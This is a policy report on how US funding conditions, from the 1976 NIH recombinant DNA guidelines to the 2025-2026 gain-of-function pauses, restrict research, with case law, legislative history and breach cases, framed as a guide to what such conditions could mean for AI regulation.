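# Funding conditions as the means of enforcing pauses in biological research, and what they imply for AI

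## What is a funding condition, and how can it stop research?

A funding condition is a requirement that someone accepts in exchange for public money, and the government enforces it by withholding or withdrawing the money. For fifty years the United States has relied on such conditions, more than on laws, to restrict risky biology. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, attached safety rules to its grants in 1976. The federal government paused funding for certain virus experiments in 2014, suspended a wider class of work in 2025, and in July 2026 issued a policy barring all agencies from funding such work. None of these steps made an experiment a crime. Private capital pays for training the most capable AI models, so whether this method could work for AI depends largely on whom a funding condition reaches.

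Recombinant DNA, which comes up throughout this report, is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources, often different species. A cell that takes up the joined molecule copies it along with its own DNA. Scientists used this to get bacteria to make human insulin.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* cites the American Society for Microbiology, which says the experiments that raise safety concerns are "an extremely small subset" of the field. The public dispute is about that subset, which is work that could make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible.

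### Statutes, regulations, guidelines and conditions

Reports of a "ban" on research often fail to distinguish between four kinds of rule: statutes, regulations, guidelines and funding conditions. Congress passes statutes, which bind everyone within their terms. Agencies issue regulations under powers that statutes give them, and these also have the force of law. For example, the select agent rules bind anyone who holds listed pathogens or toxins, whoever pays for the work. A guideline describes what an agency considers good practice and is not binding on its own. A funding condition binds those who accept the funding.

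| | Whom it binds | What a breach costs | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone within its terms | Fines, court orders or prison, as the statute provides | Slowly: both houses of Congress and usually the president must agree |
| Regulation | Everyone within its terms, inside the limits of the statute behind it | Penalties under that statute, sometimes loss of a licence or registration | Usually months or years: the agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and answers them |
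| Guideline | Nobody, on its own | Nothing in law | Quickly: the agency publishes a new text |
| Funding condition | Those who accept the money | Loss of the money, repayment, exclusion from later awards | Within days for new awards, with more difficulty for old ones |

A guideline becomes a funding condition when an agency writes it into the terms of its awards, which is how NIH enforced its 1976 safety rules. The wording can stay the same. A university laboratory with a grant must then follow the guideline, while a company without one may ignore it.

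Funding conditions can also change much faster than law. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research. NIH issued its first notice on carrying out the order two days later, according to the list of earlier announcements in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

### Grants, contracts and subawards

The federal government funds outside research mainly through grants and contracts. Under a contract, it specifies the work and buys something for its own use, such as a batch of vaccine or a set of test results. Under a grant, it supports a project because the project serves a public purpose, and the recipient proposes and largely runs the work. A grant recipient may pass part of the money to another institution as a subaward, and the funder's conditions normally apply to that institution too. For example, a laboratory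 on another continent that receives a subaward from a university in Ohio would normally have to meet the US funder's conditions.

The difference between a grant and a contract matters most when the government wants to end the funding early. Federal contracts normally contain a "termination for convenience" clause, which lets the agency end the contract whenever that suits the government, provided it pays the contractor for work done and some of the cost of winding up. Grants have had no general clause of this kind. According to a report by the news site Healthbeat, relayed in 105.5 The Dove's *NYC public health system braces for federal grant cuts*, an agency currently cannot cancel such a grant without cause.

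NIH ended many research grants in 2025, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court. The Court left the terminations in place while the case went on, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026). Justice Barrett, whose opinion some lower courts treat as controlling, thought that a challenge to the terminations probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government, but that an ordinary district court could review the policy behind them. A recipient may therefore have to sue in two courts, and the laboratory gets no money from the grant in the meantime.

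The White House wants to make grants as easy to end as contracts. On 29 May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and 41 other agencies proposed rewriting the government's common procedures for grants. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) summarises the proposal, which would let an agency end an award whenever that was in the agency's interest, including when the award no longer fitted its priorities. *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion, New Compliance Mandates*, by the law firm Wiley, traces this power to the convenience clause in federal contracts. An agency could also suspend any award for up to 90 days, according to Akin's *Proposed 2 CFR Part 200 Changes* (2026).

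Congress has barred OMB from finishing the proposed rule before 11 December, through a stopgap spending law signed on 2 September (Nonprofit Brief, *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, 2026). In early November, OMB was still arranging consultations with tribal governments (The Legal 500, *Tribes*, 2026). If the rule takes effect in roughly its present form, it will be considerably easier to halt a class of experiments in the middle of a grant.

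### How money halts an experiment

An agency that wants work to stop can refuse new awards, suspend current ones, or bar a recipient from future ones. Refusal is the easiest to defend, since hardly anyone has a right to a new grant, but it works slowly. A project with two years left on its grant can continue, although NIH pays most grants in yearly instalments and can shorten the wait by withholding the next one. Suspension stops payments at once, and few university laboratories can keep paying for salaries, animals and equipment for long without them.

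Exclusion from funding is mainly a deterrent. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), an institution or lead researcher who breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. A large university may hold hundreds of other federal grants, so it could lose far more than the budget of the experiment that broke the rules. That gives its administrators a reason to make sure their researchers comply.

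All of these steps leave the experiment lawful. A researcher who finds other funding may continue it, unless the condition also covers work funded by others. When a recipient breaks a condition, the consequences usually concern the funding too. The agency may give notice and a chance to correct the violation, demand repayment, end the award, or bar the recipient from later awards. Someone who falsely certifies compliance may also face a claim under the False Claims Act, an anti-fraud statute.

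How much pressure a funding condition creates depends on how badly the recipient needs the money. *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* (2026), a law review article, gives the example of hospital desegregation. A federal court had ruled that racial segregation in federally funded hospitals was unconstitutional, yet segregation remained common across the South. In 1965 non-discrimination became a condition of payment under Medicare, the new federal insurance for the elderly. With a great deal of money at stake, most hospitals desegregated within months. A laboratory with little or no federal income faces no such pressure, however strict the condition.

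### What the Constitution allows

The power to attach conditions comes from the Spending Clause of the Constitution, under which Congress may spend for the "general Welfare". Courts liken the arrangement to a contract, in which the recipient knowingly and voluntarily accepts terms in return for money. In *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026), a prisoner sought damages from two prison officials personally, under a law tied to federal prison funding. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Supreme Court refused because the officials' employer had accepted the federal terms but the officials themselves had not. A company that takes no federal money is in much the same position, and this is the main gap in any funding pause.

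*South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) is the leading U.S. Supreme Court case on what Congress may require of those who accept federal money. Congress had decided to withhold 5% of certain highway grants from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and South Dakota sued. The Court upheld the condition and said it would be valid even if Congress had no power to set a drinking age directly. But the Court said that the spending must serve the general welfare, and that Congress must state the condition clearly enough for a recipient to choose "cognizant of the consequences". The condition should relate to the federal interest in the programme and must not violate another part of the Constitution. The Court also warned that an offer could be so generous that "pressure turns into compulsion".

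These limits protect research institutions less than one might expect. The Supreme Court has never struck down a condition for being unrelated to the spending. It has found compulsion only once, in 2012, when Congress told states to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, or risk losing all their existing Medicaid money, which came to more than 10% of most states' revenue. The protection against compulsion comes from the rights of states, and some lower courts doubt that private recipients can use it. A private university that depends on federal grants would probably fail if it argued that it had no real choice but to accept a condition. A state university might do a little better, because some courts have looked at how much of its budget a public institution would lose.

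In biology, where presidents and agencies have imposed the pauses, a more important weakness is that an agency may impose a condition only if Congress has delegated it the power to do so. A recipient can ask a court to set aside a condition that exceeds that power. A funding pause is quick because it needs no vote, but the lack of a vote also leaves it open to challenge. *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* argues for stricter review of conditions that the executive creates on its own authority, since these need no public debate and can be "targeted, ephemeral, and secret". The article also concedes that heavy judicial review could interfere with the ordinary running of programmes.

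### Can a condition govern other people's money?

Universities combine federal grants with money from companies, charities and states, so it matters whether a federal condition can also cover research that others fund. Justice O'Connor, dissenting in *South Dakota v. Dole*, argued that conditions should stay close to what the money buys. In the passage reprinted on the National Constitution Center's page about the case, she accepts that Congress may insist on a safe highway when it pays for one, but denies that it may use highway money to change a state's rules in loosely related areas. By that reasoning, an agency could demand safety in an experiment it funds, but would have a harder time imposing the same demand on a privately funded experiment next door. Her view lost, and the parallel is imperfect because a pathogen that escapes next door also endangers the federally funded staff.

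The Court came closer to the question in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had offered billions of dollars to groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad, on two conditions. The groups could not spend the money on promoting prostitution, a condition nobody challenged, and they had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups objected that the second condition would constrain what they said at privately funded events, and the Court struck it down. The majority held that Congress may decide what its own programme pays for, but may not use the money to regulate speech outside the programme, when the recipient is acting "on its own time and dime". It contrasted an earlier case, *Rust v. Sullivan*, in which the Court had upheld limits on abortion counselling in federally funded family planning projects because the clinics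 stayed free to offer it through separate programmes.

This probably protects privately funded experiments less than it protects privately funded speech. A university would first have to persuade a court that the restricted activity is a constitutional right, which seems hard to argue for altering a virus and easier for publishing the results. In other cases, the Court has accepted conditions that reach well beyond the funded activity. For example, universities that take federal money must give military recruiters the same access to campus as other recruiters. Some agencies now ask grant recipients for certifications that require an assessment of the whole institution, according to National Law Review's *Federal Certification and Contracting Requirements for Colleges and Universities* (2026).

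A safety condition covering all work of one kind at a university, whoever funds it, looks defensible if Congress has given the agency the power to impose it. The amount of funding at risk may matter more. Some lower courts have objected when an agency threatened all of a recipient's funding over a condition unrelated to most of the programmes it funded.

### Five laboratories

The simplest way to compare rules is to ask which of five laboratories planning the same experiment each rule would require to stop.

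- **Laboratory A** is a university laboratory working on a federal grant.
- **Laboratory B** is at the same university, but a company pays for the project.
- **Laboratory C** belongs to a company that takes no federal money.
- **Laboratory D** is abroad and receives a subaward from an American grant.
- **Laboratory E** is abroad and receives no American money.

A guideline on its own stops none of them. If an agency only refuses to fund the experiment, A and D must stop or find another funder, and the others can continue. An institution-wide condition, which covers all work of a given kind at the recipient institution, also stops B, even though the government doesn't fund that project, because the university must halt it or risk losing its federal grants. A statute could stop A, B and C. It would not normally apply to D or E unless Congress extended it abroad, and enforcing it there would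 be a separate problem.

Within the United States, the difficulty is Laboratory C, because no funding condition can compel a company that neither has nor wants federal money. The U.S. Government accepts this in a footnote to the July 2026 policy, where it states that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American entities would require "additional statutory action".

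## Why did the 1976 recombinant DNA rules bind only those who took federal money?

NIH issued its 1976 safety rules for recombinant DNA as a condition of its grants and contracts. Nine months later, in March 1977, federal officials concluded that covering everyone else would take a new statute. Over the next three years, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, but none passed. The footnote in the July 2026 policy repeats the officials' 1977 conclusion.

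### From a voluntary pause to a condition on grants

The first restriction was voluntary, and scientists proposed it themselves. In 1973, biologists at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers of joining DNA from different species. One worry was that a harmless bacterium might acquire genes that made it cause disease. The academy appointed a committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain the molecules. The letter also asked NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines and called for an international meeting.

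That meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft environmental impact statement, 150 people attended, including 52 scientists from abroad, 16 members of the press and four lawyers. They concluded that most work could go ahead with precautions matched to the suspected danger of each experiment, but that some experiments were too dangerous to do yet. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met immediately afterwards, and NIH adopted the Asilomar recommendations as interim guidelines.

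A researcher who ignored those recommendations faced no penalty. NIH described compliance in 1976 as high but expected it to erode with time.

The advisory committee spent the rest of 1975 writing detailed rules. Most critics who wrote in about its summer draft thought it too lax, and others thought it too strict. In December the members compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. Donald Fredrickson, who had become director of NIH that July, then had to decide whether to accept the result. He admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that in the autumn of 1975 he could not have explained the difference between a federal guideline and a regulation. He insisted on a public hearing, which he held in February 1976, although the law let him issue guidelines for NIH's own researchers without one.

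He issued the NIH Guidelines on 23 June 1976. They banned some experiments, including any that took DNA from the more dangerous disease-causing organisms, and the deliberate release of altered organisms. For everything else they set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with open benches, to P4, a sealed facility of the kind built for organisms that could start a serious epidemic. Many experiments also had to use weakened host organisms that would be unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The Guidelines were stricter than Asilomar on several points and, unlike Asilomar, carried a penalty, the loss of NIH funding for anyone who did not comply.

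NIH (1976) announced that the rules would govern its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, about 25,000 recipients. It only expected other laboratories to adopt them. Fredrickson also planned to ask scientific journal editors to have authors describe the containment they had used, which would put some pressure on researchers whom NIH did not pay.

### Why Fredrickson preferred guidelines

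NIH could not have bound everyone on its own authority. It based the rules on two sections of the Public Health Service Act that let the government carry out research and pay others to do it. Those sections gave NIH authority over work it paid for, but not over work a company did in its own laboratory with its own money.

Fredrickson knew that the rules would leave a gap because NIH supported, in his words, "most but by no means all of the affected research", and before issuing them he explained them to other agencies, congressional staff and companies. But he did not want NIH to become a regulator, because he thought that tying the rules more firmly to formal procedures would make them harder to change as evidence came in. Scientists used to running their own research also found guidelines easier to accept than law, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the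 Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

He was also in a hurry. Scientists were becoming less willing to follow the Asilomar agreement, and critics in several towns were threatening to regulate or prohibit the research themselves if no federal standard appeared soon. A full environmental review could have taken years, so he issued the rules before starting one. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, sued in May 1977 to stop all the research. In a separate case over a single risk-assessment experiment, a federal court ruled in March 1978 that NIH had examined the consequences closely enough.

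The flexibility that Fredrickson wanted was slow to appear. By his own account the rules needed revising within six months, but the 1976 text contained no procedure for revision, and they stayed almost unchanged until January 1979. Much of the delay came from arguments about the procedure for changing them. The revised text included one, under which NIH publishes a proposal, takes comments, and has the advisory committee vote in public. The rules then changed about every three months, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, and most of the changes relaxed them. If Congress had written the 1976 containment levels into a statute, each of those changes might have needed another act of Congress.

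Erwin Chargaff, a prominent biochemist, objected that the agency paying for most of the research should not also police it. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, takes up this objection in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He accepts the theoretical case for separating the two jobs as a good one, but thinks the arrangement worked reasonably well. One of his reasons is that most of the money for recombinant DNA research in the 1970s was federal, so researchers knew they could lose their funding if they broke the rules.

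If Walters is right, a funding condition weakens as private funding grows. According to NIH figures he cites, the federal government spent $6.8 billion on all health-related research in 1986 and industry spent $6.2 billion. By 1995 the federal government was spending $13.4 billion and industry $18.6 billion.

### The alternatives NIH considered

The draft environmental impact statement listed five other courses, and NIH gave its reasons for rejecting or doubting each.

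- **Do nothing.** The research would have continued under the Asilomar recommendations, faster and more cheaply. NIH thought that this would greatly increase the chance of a hazardous organism escaping.
- **Refuse to fund any recombinant DNA experiments.** NIH pointed out that the research could continue with other money, in the United States and abroad, so the risk would fall but not disappear. It also expected to lose its influence over the safety standards of other countries, which were using its rules as a model.
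- **Write different guidelines.** One version would have sent every permitted experiment to a P4 facility. There were so few of these that NIH considered it equivalent to banning much of the research.
- **Judge each project separately, without written rules.** This would have allowed constant reassessment, but NIH doubted that it could find enough qualified reviewers and saw a danger of arbitrary decisions.
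- **Regulate all such research, whoever paid for it.** NIH saw the advantage of uniform rules. Against this it set the cost of new administrative machinery, the time Congress would need and the difficulty of changing a law as knowledge improved.

Refusing all funding would also have left any laboratory that found a private sponsor free to continue without federal safety rules. By funding most of the research, NIH kept the power to set conditions on it.

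NIH left open the possibility of general regulation, suggesting that it could ask the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces workplace safety law, to apply the rules at all the facilities that agency covered. It also reported that non-federal groups had promised to comply voluntarily with reasonable guidelines.

### One set of rules for all federal money

Before he issued the rules, Fredrickson had asked his department, Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), to seek a presidential order coordinating the agencies. The secretary agreed, but nothing came from the White House. In July 1976 Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits wrote to President Ford, urging him to explore every possible way of applying the rules in "all sectors of the research community". Ford issued instructions in September, and an interagency committee chaired by Fredrickson first met on 4 November.

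The agencies that funded research were easily persuaded, and all of them had endorsed the rules by the end of that month. Each could enforce the rules through its own grants, as NIH could. Johnson (1982) explains in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a brief for Congress, that the agencies agreed to require compliance from the researchers they funded. The rules then covered nearly all federally funded work, but they still did not cover privately funded work.

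To see whether existing law could close this gap, the committee asked officials from the regulatory agencies, with their lawyers, to examine four statutes that Congress had written for other purposes. These were the workplace safety law of 1970, a law on toxic chemicals, a law on the transport of hazardous materials, and section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, which concerned the spread of communicable disease. Fredrickson described the result in the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment's *Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232* (1977), a hearing transcript. No law or combination of laws clearly covered all of the research. The lawyers thought that the government could stretch the existing laws to cover most of it, but that anyone affected would probably challenge this in court.

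The full committee therefore recommended a new statute, in a report that reached HEW secretary Joseph Califano on 15 March 1977. Environmental Law Reporter (1977) saw "no serious question" that Congress could regulate the research under the Commerce Clause, its power over trade between the states. Congress could have regulated Laboratory C, the company without federal money, but it had not done so.

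The committee proposed that HEW license laboratories and register their projects. Officials had trouble separating research from pilot production, so they recommended a law covering any production or use of recombinant DNA. They also wanted protection for trade secrets and a national standard that would override state and local rules. In *Summary Statement*, Fredrickson (1977) told a Senate subcommittee in April that licensing and registration would let the government identify all users and make sure they followed the rules.

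### Why Congress passed no law

Fredrickson counted 12 bills in the 95th Congress, which sat in 1977 and 1978. Talbot, who also worked at NIH, counted 16 in 1977 alone. The most extreme proposal was a complete moratorium until the government had assessed the risks. Other bills would have licensed researchers and laboratories. Four committees held hearings, with more than 100 witnesses.

Two bills made it through committee, but neither reached a floor vote. Kennedy introduced the administration's bill, S. 1217, on 1 April 1977 and then rewrote it extensively. His committee reported it in July, but in October the Senate majority leader, Robert Byrd, had it put aside. The House tried a smaller measure, H.R. 11192, in 1978. Burke Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a paper for the House commerce committee, describes it as a two-year interim law extending the appropriate NIH safety requirements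 to all public and private work. Two House committees reported it that spring.

The last attempt at legislation would have required much less. In January 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson III introduced S. 2234, which would have made anyone not covered by the NIH rules notify the government of their genetic engineering work. Congress took no action on it.

One argument for a law was that a dangerous organism would be equally dangerous no matter who paid for the experiment. Advocates could also point to earlier technologies. Environmental Law Reporter suggested that early public scrutiny might have reduced the harm from nuclear waste, pesticides and PCBs, a class of toxic industrial chemicals.

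Some scientists and officials wanted federal rules for a different reason: to prevent a patchwork of local ones. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a moratorium on research at the P3 and P4 levels at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A review board of residents who had known nothing about recombinant DNA heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended that the work resume, with a few restrictions beyond NIH's. The council agreed in February 1977. Time's *Doomsday* reported that most scientists were relieved, since they had feared a "hodgepodge" of local restrictions.

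Opponents argued that Congress was about to write into law a response to a danger that nobody had observed. NIH itself had stressed in 1976 that recombinant DNA technology had created no known hazardous agent. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that E. coli K-12, the weakened laboratory bacterium that most researchers used, was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. That month 137 delegates to the Gordon Conference, whose 1973 meeting had first raised the alarm, wrote to Congress to oppose Kennedy's bill, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* in Reason, a magazine that clearly sympathised with them. Many scientists also disliked the heavy penalties in the early drafts, and Zimmerman thought that some mistook any federal involvement for repression.

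The supporters of legislation were divided too. Some insisted that a federal law should override stricter local rules, while others thought that towns should remain free to go further. The National Library of Medicine describes a Congress split among members who wanted strong penalties, those who trusted scientists to regulate themselves and those who preferred to leave the matter to local government. Meanwhile, the problem was beginning to look smaller, because private companies were doing little of this research and their trade association, the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, had adopted the NIH Guidelines as its standard by March 1977.

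Fading fear of the research was probably the main reason Congress passed no statute. Support for legislation declined through 1977 and 1978 as the scientific evidence became more reassuring and scientists' organisations lobbied against the bills. Fredrickson had presented the case for a statute to both houses in the spring of 1977, but in his history, written after the revised rules took effect in January 1979, he hoped that nobody would soon revive the idea. He was not a neutral witness, since he had spent three years defending guidelines as the better method.

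By 1983, according to Talbot, New York State and Maryland had made the NIH Guidelines mandatory, as had towns such as Princeton, New Jersey, and Berkeley, California. Whether a company without federal money had to follow the guidelines could therefore depend on its location.

### Using the powers of other agencies

After the bills of 1977 and 1978 failed, Califano returned to the idea of using existing law. When NIH released its revised rules in December 1978, he took steps to have the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators use their powers to extend the rules to private research. The FDA announced on 22 December that it intended to propose regulations.

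This approach could work without a new statute because companies need FDA approval to sell drugs, even if they have never taken a federal grant. But the FDA has much less power over research that never leads to a product, and the interagency committee had already warned that broad readings of existing law would invite lawsuits.

Sources disagree about how far the attempt got. The National Library of Medicine states that the FDA and other agencies compelled the few private laboratories then using the technique to follow the rules. Talbot (1983) and Johnson (1982) both describe industry's compliance as voluntary, and Johnson's chronology lists the FDA's announcement but no resulting regulation. Their accounts are more likely to be right, because they wrote at the time and because NIH added a section on voluntary compliance to its rules in January 1980, which would have had little purpose if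 the FDA was already forcing companies to comply. Fredrickson claimed only that Califano's steps had been "helpful in exploring an alternative to a new law".

### The proposal to make the rules voluntary

By 1981 there was pressure to remove the condition on federal money as well. NIH had already exempted many experiments and lowered the containment required for others. On 23 April 1981 its advisory committee discussed a proposal from two of its members, the biologists David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter asking scientists to pause, and Allan Campbell. They proposed turning the rules into a voluntary code of laboratory practice, reducing containment for most experiments and abolishing every penalty for ignoring the rules.

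Under this proposal, Laboratory A, with its federal grant, would have been as free to ignore the rules as Laboratory C. The committee passed the question to a working group led by Susan Gottesman, an NIH scientist. Her group did not agree that the rules should become voluntary, but it was willing to drop the detailed requirements for who sat on each institution's biosafety committee.

In September Baltimore offered a compromise, which the advisory committee amended and published for comment in December. The amended version replaced the list of prohibited experiments with warnings against certain kinds of work. Three days later NIH published an alternative at Gottesman's request. Her version kept the rules mandatory for institutions that received NIH funding and required advance approval from NIH or the local biosafety committee for some experiments.

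In February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for Gottesman's version. Fredrickson, who had left NIH by then, had also wanted to relax the rules without abolishing them. Walters explains in the memoir's foreword that he and the committee's chairman, the former congressman Ray Thornton, saw a continuing oversight body as a way to advise scientists and reassure the public. NIH's acting director accepted the committee's choice, and the new text appeared on 21 April 1982. Private companies could still choose whether to follow it.

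## How did one grant bind a whole university, and what happened to those who broke the rules?

Under the rules that NIH kept mandatory in 1982, a university that took NIH money for one recombinant DNA project had to follow the NIH Guidelines in all its recombinant DNA projects, including any that a company or charity paid for. In the best-documented breaches, NIH either did nothing or acted against one researcher's grants and left the university's other funding in place.

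### From one grant to every project

The April 2002 edition of the NIH Guidelines covered all recombinant DNA research "conducted at or sponsored by" an institution that received any NIH support for such research (NIH, 2002). As a condition of that support, the institution had to make sure the research complied, "irrespective of the source of funding". NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994) defined who was covered in the same way, and NIH was already enforcing a similar rule in 1981.

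Many researchers did not realise this. In a May 2002 notice, NIH reminded them that "even privately funded projects" had to comply if the organisation had any NIH contract, grant or other support for this kind of work (NIH, 2002). A year later, Shipp and Patterson (2003), two officials of the NIH office that ran the system, wrote in *The National Institutes of Health System for Enhancing the Science, Safety* that the point was still often misunderstood. They explained that safety rules work only if all the researchers in a facility follow them.

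Suppose Laboratory A has an NIH grant for recombinant DNA work, and a company funds Laboratory B at the same university. The conditions of the NIH grant apply to both laboratories. If Laboratory B breaks the rules, NIH cannot stop the company's payments, but it can suspend or end Laboratory A's funding, even though Laboratory A did nothing wrong. The university and the researchers in Laboratory A therefore have a reason to supervise Laboratory B.

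An NIH grant binds the whole university only if it pays for recombinant DNA research. Under the 2002 wording, a university whose only NIH grant paid for a survey of smoking habits would not have been covered. The company could also move Laboratory B's project to its own building, where, like Laboratory C, it would be free to ignore the rules. A company with its own NIH grant for recombinant DNA research could not escape the rules this way, because the Guidelines define an institution as any public or private entity, so one small grant would bind the whole company.

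Because the rules covered research "sponsored by" a university, it could not avoid them by paying for an experiment somewhere else. The rules also covered tests in humans of recombinant DNA materials developed with NIH money, if the institution that developed the materials sponsored the tests or took part in them. Supplying the materials did not count as taking part.

If a recombinant DNA project broke the rules, even a privately funded one, NIH could suspend, limit or end its funding for recombinant DNA research at the institution. It could instead require the institution to get NIH approval before starting any recombinant DNA project. These rules did not put the institution's other NIH money at risk, so the threat was narrower than the one in the July 2026 policy, although recombinant DNA work may be a large share of the research at a modern medical school.

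If NIH carried out its full threat and withdrew all its recombinant DNA money from a university, it would also remove what made the rules binding there. The university could then continue the research with private money, unless another federal agency's grant still required it to comply.

### Who checks the experiments

The Guidelines leave most of the checking to the institution. The lead researcher first places the organism in one of four risk groups. Group 1 organisms do not cause disease in healthy adults, while those in group 4 are likely to cause serious or fatal disease for which there is usually no treatment. The researcher then proposes a level of containment based on both the risk group and the planned work, since some kinds of work call for more protection than the risk group alone would suggest.

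The proposal goes to the institutional biosafety committee, which checks the researcher's assessment, the facilities and staff training. A committee needs at least five members, including at least two with no affiliation with the institution. According to Shipp and Patterson, these outsiders are there to represent the surrounding community and its concerns about health and the environment. The equivalent committees for animal research need only one outsider.

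The amount of review depends on the risk. In 2003 some low-risk experiments were exempt, and for others the researcher only had to notify the committee when the work began. Experiments with more dangerous organisms needed the committee's approval in advance, and a few kinds also needed approval from NIH. The national advisory committee once reviewed far more of this work, but it stopped reviewing particular kinds of experiment as evidence showed they were low-risk.

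The institution must register its committee with NIH and update the list of members every year. It must report significant problems, violations and research-related accidents or illnesses within 30 days. Some accidents require an immediate report, including possible exposures in the laboratories with the highest containment.

Anyone may report a violation to NIH and the institution. The institution then takes action, usually through its biosafety committee, and sends NIH a full report. The university therefore investigates a breach that could cost it money, and NIH largely depends on its findings.

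### San Francisco, 1977: a plasmid without a certificate

In early 1977 several groups were racing to clone the rat insulin gene. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the United States for only six months, was working on it at the University of California, San Francisco, with NIH support. He needed a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that can carry a foreign gene into a bacterium. The Guidelines allowed only plasmids that NIH had certified.

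In January the NIH advisory committee had approved a new plasmid, pBR322, subject to further data. A colleague told Ullrich the news by telephone, and he started work. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a national bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan accepts that Ullrich did not know the NIH director still had to certify the plasmid.

The researchers found out at a meeting on 4 February. They made no new clones after that, but they kept working with the ones they had until at least 3 March. In mid-March William Rutter, the head of the department, telephoned DeWitt Stetten, NIH's deputy director for science. Rutter later testified that he had handled the call so as "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". Neither he nor the other laboratory head, Howard Goodman, made a formal report to NIH. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and cloned the gene again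 with a different plasmid, which NIH certified in April. Rutter and Goodman announced the success at a press conference in May without mentioning the breach.

The university's biosafety committee also failed to find out what had happened. Its chairman heard rumours through a laboratory technician in May and raised the matter in June, but the committee later told NIH that it had not known enough to recognise a violation. William Gartland, who ran NIH's recombinant DNA office, apparently learned of it on 9 September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, telephoned him. Wade's article appeared on 30 September, and the Senate held hearings in November. The university and NIH both investigated and took no further action.

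The breach put nobody in danger. Tests in May had shown that pBR322 was among the safest plasmids available, and NIH certified it in July. The investigations had missed important facts, which came out in a patent dispute between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly, in which Lilly could demand documents and question the scientists under oath. In December 1995 a federal judge found that the researchers had knowingly broken the rules by continuing after the February meeting. The university was appealing the judgment when Cook-Deegan wrote.

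NIH paid for this research and could have withdrawn the money. The risk of losing it did not stop the researchers in February, when they were close to winning the race, and may even have discouraged them from reporting what they had done.

### Harvard, 1977: a suspension without a breach

Soon after Wade's article, attention turned to Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who had served on the committee that wrote the Guidelines but called the dangers of recombinant DNA "imaginary". The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, learned through a Freedom of Information Act request that NIH had no signed agreement covering his experiments.

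Thomas could not use his grants for recombinant DNA research for five months while Harvard and NIH investigated. They concluded that his laboratory had followed the rules throughout, and that he, Harvard and NIH shared the blame for the missing paperwork. He had also tried to hurry Harvard's biosafety committee into approving his laboratory by claiming that NIH was holding up his grants until the committee did so. Cook-Deegan considers this unethical, but not a breach of the Guidelines.

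Thomas's case is better evidence for the power of funding conditions than that of the San Francisco researchers. He thought the rules were pointless and said so publicly, yet nobody in his laboratory claimed he had broken them. His case also shows that a funder can impose a heavy burden before it has established any wrongdoing, since five months without funding would seriously harm most laboratories.

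### Martin Cline, 1980: private money and patients abroad

Martin Cline, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), headed a division of its medical school. In 1979 he asked a UCLA committee for permission to try treating inherited blood diseases by putting working genes into patients' blood-forming cells. A year later, the committee had not decided. In July 1980 he treated two women with thalassaemia, an inherited form of anaemia, one in Israel and the other in Italy.

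He had told the Israeli reviewers that he would not use recombinant DNA, and they had asked UCLA and NIH whether the Guidelines applied to his plan. He then used recombinant DNA in both countries. He later explained that he had expected it to work better and saw no extra risk to the patients. UCLA's committee rejected his proposal that month because it wanted more mouse experiments first.

Rumours of the experiments spread among blood specialists and reached an NIH scientist. A bioethicist at NIH telephoned Cline, who denied having done them. On 8 September NIH wrote to UCLA's chancellor to ask about them, and in October the Los Angeles Times published the story. UCLA asked Cline to step down temporarily as head of his division, according to The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980). He had resigned from that post by the time an NIH committee finished its report in May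 1981.

The federal decision on Cline's appeal, the Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), shows how the institution-wide condition applied. Cline had paid for the experiments with non-federal money that UCLA administered, although NIH had supported their early stages. The board treated UCLA as the sponsor, and because UCLA received NIH support, Cline needed its biosafety committee's approval even for experiments on patients in Naples. He had also broken separate federal rules protecting research participants, which Cook-Deegan considers a much more serious violation, so the penalty cannot be attributed to the recombinant DNA rules alone.

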